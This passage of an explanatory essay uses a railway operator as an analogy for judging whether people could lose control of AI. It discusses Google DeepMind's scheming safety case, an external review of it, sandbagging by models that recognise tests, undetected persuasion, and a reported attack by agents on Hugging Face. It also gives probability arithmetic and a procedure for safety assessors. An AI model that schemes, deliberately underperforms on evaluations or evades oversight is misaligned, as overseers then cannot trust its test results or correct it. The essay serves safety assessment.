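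Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how much authority AI has. A falling override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that people have stopped checking or that the system makes fewer mistakes. Planting errors to see whether people catch them could help distinguish these explanations. The loss of human control might become irreversible because reversing it would require AI systems to hand power back, because removing them would be costly, or because people no longer had the skills to take over.

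### Whether people could improve at a comparable pace

The railway could try to raise its engineers' abilities instead of just preserving them. Hiring more selectively would help immediately, but the gain would mostly be one-time. If ability follows a normal distribution and the railway has a perfect test, the best of ten applicants will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred will be 2.51. Ten times as many applicants therefore add less than one standard deviation. Real tests are imperfect, so the gains would be smaller, and the supply of good applicants will shrink if students and junior staff learn less.

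Education raises ability too, but slowly. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. Stimulant drugs have at best small effects on healthy people's test performance.

Genetic selection might do more. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 11.5 points, if parents could predict each embryo's genetic potential perfectly. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. Selection also raises serious ethical objections, and it would take a generation. A child born from this selection today would be ready to join the railway's engineers around 2050, whereas AI systems took only fourteen months to learn to solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

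None of these methods comes close to that pace. The engineers' tools could, because they improve along with AI, and a better proof checker or monitor can make everyone who uses it more capable within a day. But most of those tools will be AI systems themselves, so the engineers will need enough skill to notice when one is wrong.

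## Using cognitive differences to assess the risk of losing control

The railway's directors may want to use these comparisons to judge whether the company is likely to lose control of its AI system. People usually argue either that humans will keep control because AI lacks an ability it would need to take control, or that humans will lose control because AI exceeds them at something important. Both arguments depend on premises that people often leave unstated.

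### When AI lacks an ability

Suppose a consultant tells the railway that its system is bad at predicting which parts of a package the engineers will check, and that it therefore can't hide a fault from them. Her conclusion needs four premises:

1. The system would need that ability to hide a fault.
2. If the system had the ability, her test would have revealed it.
3. Nothing else can take its place, such as a notes file, another AI system or a careless employee.
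4. The system will go on lacking the ability for as long as the railway relies on her conclusion.

If each premise has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, leaving a 19% chance that her argument fails. The chance that the railway loses control may be much smaller, because even if the argument fails, the system might have no tendency to hide faults, or the engineers might find a hidden fault while they can still restore the old software.

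The premises are probably not independent, because one mistake can undermine several of them. If the consultant misunderstands how engineers review software, she may be wrong both about which abilities matter and about which tests would reveal them. With four premises at 95% each, the chance that all four hold is 81% if they are independent, and dependence can't lower it much. It is 80% if no two can fail together and 95% if they always fail together. Dependence matters far more when the premises are weaker. At 70% each, independence gives 24%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

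More seriously, the 95% may be too high in all four cases for the same reason. If the consultant wrote the test, chose the premises and wants to keep the contract, all four figures come from one source. The directors should ask what single mistake would make several of the figures wrong.

### How long the lack has to last

If a gap in ability has a probability *r* of closing each year, the chance that it is still open after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ:

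| Yearly chance of closing | Still open after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |

If the gap has a 20% chance of closing each year, the consultant's argument has only a 9% chance of holding for ten years, even if her other three premises each stay at 95%. To be 90% sure that a gap will last thirty years, she would need its yearly chance of closing to be below about 0.35%. The history of deep learning can't support an estimate that low, and the gaps on two famous tests nearly closed in fourteen months.

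This calculation also assumes that each year is independent of the last, which is unlikely. Suppose a gap is equally likely to be persistent, with a 5% chance of closing each year, or fragile, with a 35% chance. The average chance of closing in the first year is still 20%, but the gap now has a 31% chance of lasting ten years instead of 11%, because persistent gaps often last that long. A gap that has survived a decade is therefore more likely than a new one to survive the next year. This is little help in predicting how long a recently measured weakness will last, especially if the measurement encourages developers to work on it.

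A claim that AI will lack an ability for decades needs a reason why AI can't gain it, not just evidence that AI lacks it now. The limit on predicting chaotic events is such a reason, since it applies to any forecaster. Few claims about mental abilities have a comparable reason behind them. Staying in control of AI for thirty years requires safeguards that still work when AI gains the missing ability, or a way to notice promptly when it does.

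### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Phuong and colleagues argue that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. They use tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's deployment, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight.

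This argument holds if the model lacks either ability. If there is a 10% chance that the model has each ability, and the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that it has both. But if the abilities tend to develop together, or one flaw in the testing hides both, the chance could be as high as 10%.

DeepMind has since repeated the tests on newer models, and reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. A model that succeeds 6% of the time would fail 50 independent attempts about once in 22 tries, so 50 failures aren't enough to confidently rule out a success rate that high. A low success rate gives some protection in real use, where a failed attempt might alert somebody, but less if the model makes many attempts that nobody notices.

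The argument from inability affected how Google DeepMind interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This inference is legitimate if the four premises hold, but if DeepMind underestimated the model's abilities, it would also have underestimated the importance of the model's deceptive tendencies.

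Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's results on the other awareness challenges were inconsistent and that its stealth was similar to its predecessor's, so it stayed below the alert level. DeepMind relies on a "safety buffer", assuming that if one model stays below the alert level, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how much models can improve between tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's February results show that some relevant scores can rise sharply in three months.

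In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's propensities and the defences against it as well as its abilities. This prepares for the time when the argument from inability fails. However, the framework requires a full safety case only at higher, "critical" levels, and it treats a model below all the levels as an acceptable risk because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required".

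### What the external review found

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the 2025 case. They looked for reasons the system might not be safe, to counter developers' tendency to confirm their own conclusions. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, admitting many of its weaknesses and publishing its tests.

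Their strongest criticism of the evidence is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness challenges check whether a model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. In the newer results, Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered three challenges. Only two challenges fall outside the group of nine, so it must have mastered at least one in the group. If the nine measure one ability, the model has shown that ability, and inconsistent scores on the rest of the nine can't show that it is missing.

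Having five stealth tests also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The reviewers found meaningful support for DeepMind's claim in two of them and weak evidence against it in two others. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

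Those two claims differ partly because DeepMind mainly tested the model, whereas employees use a system with tools, memory and access to company files. A model with little situational awareness may not need more if its instructions describe the network, its notes record how earlier jobs went, and an employee has given it more access than the job requires.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that no one could tell from any measurement when it had stopped being true. They add that DeepMind is itself trying to build some of the missing abilities, because a model that understands its situation and other people's beliefs is a better product. This makes an inability to scheme less durable than one that competitors have little reason to remove, such as an inability to recognise birdsong.

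Some of their complaints matter less. They hold the case to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, but DeepMind may not have used it to decide whether to deploy the model. They had little contact with the company, so they may have missed evidence it keeps private. They also say such gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### Oversight built for employees

DeepMind sets its threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, based on a comparison with its own staff. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues point out that this assumes that ordinary oversight has worked, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as employees, and that AI resembles employees in the ways that matter. They found no threat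 modelling or worked examples in Phuong and colleagues' paper to support this argument.

They offer two counterexamples in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its faulty software sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes.

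The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both examples were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate sabotage. But anyone able to cause such an accident could also cause it on purpose, and a saboteur who needs to succeed only once doesn't have to stay hidden afterwards. DeepMind's requirement for exceptional stealth is more plausible for a plan that takes months than for a single destructive change.

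Ordinary oversight is also weaker against AI systems because they work fast, produce a lot and share faults. One instance may have modest permissions, but together the instances may have access to more of the company than any employee does. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The risk of losing their careers or freedom also deters many employees who might get away with misconduct once.

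On the other hand, a company can record and rerun an AI system's work. Whether AI needs more or less stealth than an employee therefore depends on the company's actual oversight, including who reviews what, how soon they see it, and who can stop the system. Barrett and colleagues are right that DeepMind's case leaves this too vague to assess. The railway could write a one-page description of its own arrangements, which would help its engineers find any gaps.

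### When a system recognises the test

A test can't establish that a system lacks an ability if the system performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, a system has to recognise when it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models do that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's safety case, distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost perfect scores on three awareness challenges suggest that newer models understand their circumstances better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected before release.

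The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous ability. A system without the ability always fails the test, and a system with it fails with probability *s*, because it has an off day or holds back. After a failed test, the chance that the system has the ability is:

*P* = *s*/(1 + *s*)

If *s* is 5%, one test that finds nothing lowers the chance from 50% to about 5%. If *s* is 50%, the chance falls only to 33%, and at 90% it hardly falls. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the system recognises it every time.

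A system that recognises a test may try harder because of it, as students do in exams. *s* becomes large only if the system both recognises the test and tends to underperform when it does. One of the main attractions of arguing from inability was that it needed only facts about capability. That advantage is lost once systems can recognise tests, because the assessor then has to know something about their propensities before she can trust the measurement of their capabilities.

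Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's case is partly circular because it relies on tests that a model with enough awareness could deliberately fail. DeepMind's case still has some merit, since underperforming consistently across many tasks without leaving evidence also takes skill, and a model that reasons in readable text might reveal what it was doing. DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's chains of thought as comprehensible, but readable text can still omit the real reason for a choice.

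Assessors can also train a copy of the model directly on the test tasks and see how far its scores rise, or look for signs of a suppressed ability in the model's internal states. Neither method is conclusive. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model had weak deceptive abilities on complex tasks, but cautioned, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." It also argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, so its case did not depend on inability alone.

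### When AI exceeds people

The opposite inference starts from something AI does better than people. For example, AI systems have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters have, and someone might conclude that they will talk their overseers into giving up control. For that to follow, the advantage must at least hold against overseers who have their usual help, and the system must have both a tendency and an opportunity to use it against them.

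The evidence on persuasion only partly supports these premises. In experiments, AI had less influence, but still some, when its messages were limited in length and speed or when a second AI model gave warnings. The argument therefore applies more strongly where such precautions are absent.

Evidence about propensity is harder to interpret. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran controlled simulations on models from six developers to look for substantial misaligned behaviour. Such a search can show that a tendency exists, but the railway can't use it to estimate how often its own system would display that tendency in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations likely to bring it out.

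Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system's advantage holds against assisted overseers, a 10% chance that it tends to use the advantage against them, and a 50% chance that its work gives it an opportunity to do so. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 4%, which is far too low to conclude that people will lose control.

Even if each system is unlikely to meet all three conditions, the chance that at least one does can be high. If twenty systems each have an independent 4% chance, the combined chance is 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰). If they all share the same training and tendencies, it may stay near 4%. In either case, a claim that people are safe because AI lacks an ability has to be true of every system that could do the harm, while a warning about AI superiority can come true through just one. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for reassurance, although it doesn't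 make every warning credible.

### Losing control to a weaker system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for an active loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its judgement should carry less weight for the models of late 2026.

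Some people object that such assessments measure the wrong thing. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose varying degrees of control, and that this has been possible for a long time. If so, showing that a system is worse than people at planning or deception may be falsely reassuring.

Barrett and colleagues describe routes to severe harm that support the objection. In one, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automated checks and a reviewer approves it, but a normal variation in demand later causes failures at hospitals and airlines. In another, a company starts by letting AI write tests and documentation, then gives it more freedom as its record improves, until it writes most of the software and the staff no longer understand it. Neither route requires stealth, situational awareness or a hidden aim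 on the AI's part.

The objection defeats any argument that a system is safe simply because it is inferior to people. It is especially strong for passive loss of control, which depends on how much the railway relies on the system and whether anyone could do the work without it. A mediocre system that has replaced every engineer may be harder to remove than a brilliant one that works alongside engineers.

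Comparisons with people are still useful because severe harm and loss of control are different things. CrowdStrike's update was disastrous, but people could correct it. A software fault doesn't react to attempts to repair it, whereas an active loss of control would involve a system that prevents people from correcting it. Whether a system could do that depends heavily on its abilities relative to theirs. An assessor therefore has to decide which kind of loss she is worried about before she decides whom or what to compare.

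### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor at the railway, or at an AI company, could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the outcome to avoid, how bad it would have to be, and whether people could reverse it. State whether the concern is active or passive loss of control.
2. Describe the whole system, including its tools, memory, permissions and number of instances, and the people who oversee it with the help they actually have.
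3. Write out every premise of the argument for safety or danger, with the evidence for each. Count overlapping tests once, and say what would happen if the system had recognised them.
4. Ask someone with no stake in the answer to build the strongest opposing case before reading the original one.
5. Estimate the chance that the argument holds, both with independent premises and with a single mistake behind several of them. Identify the safeguards that would remain if it failed.
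6. Set an expiry date, name the signs that would end the assessment sooner, and give someone the authority to restrict the system when either arrives.

The expiry date can come from the same arithmetic as before. If an assessor wants to be at least *p* sure that a gap is still open, and it has a yearly chance *r* of closing, her assessment should last no longer than:

*t* = ln *p*/ln(1 − *r*) years

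If the yearly chance is 20%, the assessment can last about twelve weeks at 95% confidence. DeepMind's four months would give about 93%. If the yearly chance is 5%, the assessment can last a year at 95% confidence. The rate is a guess, so a cautious assessor would use the highest one she finds plausible. When the date passes, she should assume that the system may have the ability until new tests suggest otherwise.

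Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement. That is a sensible trigger, but a system can become more dangerous without any change to the model. The railway should also reassess its system after any of these:

- The supplier changes the weights, or the railway adds tools, lasting memory, permissions or many more instances.
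- A related model makes a sudden gain on a test of the missing ability.
- The system shows signs of recognising tests, or its reasoning becomes harder to read.
- The engineers find fewer of the faults that someone has planted for them.
- An accident or near miss happens at the railway or at another user of the same model.
- The railway can no longer run its trains on the old software.
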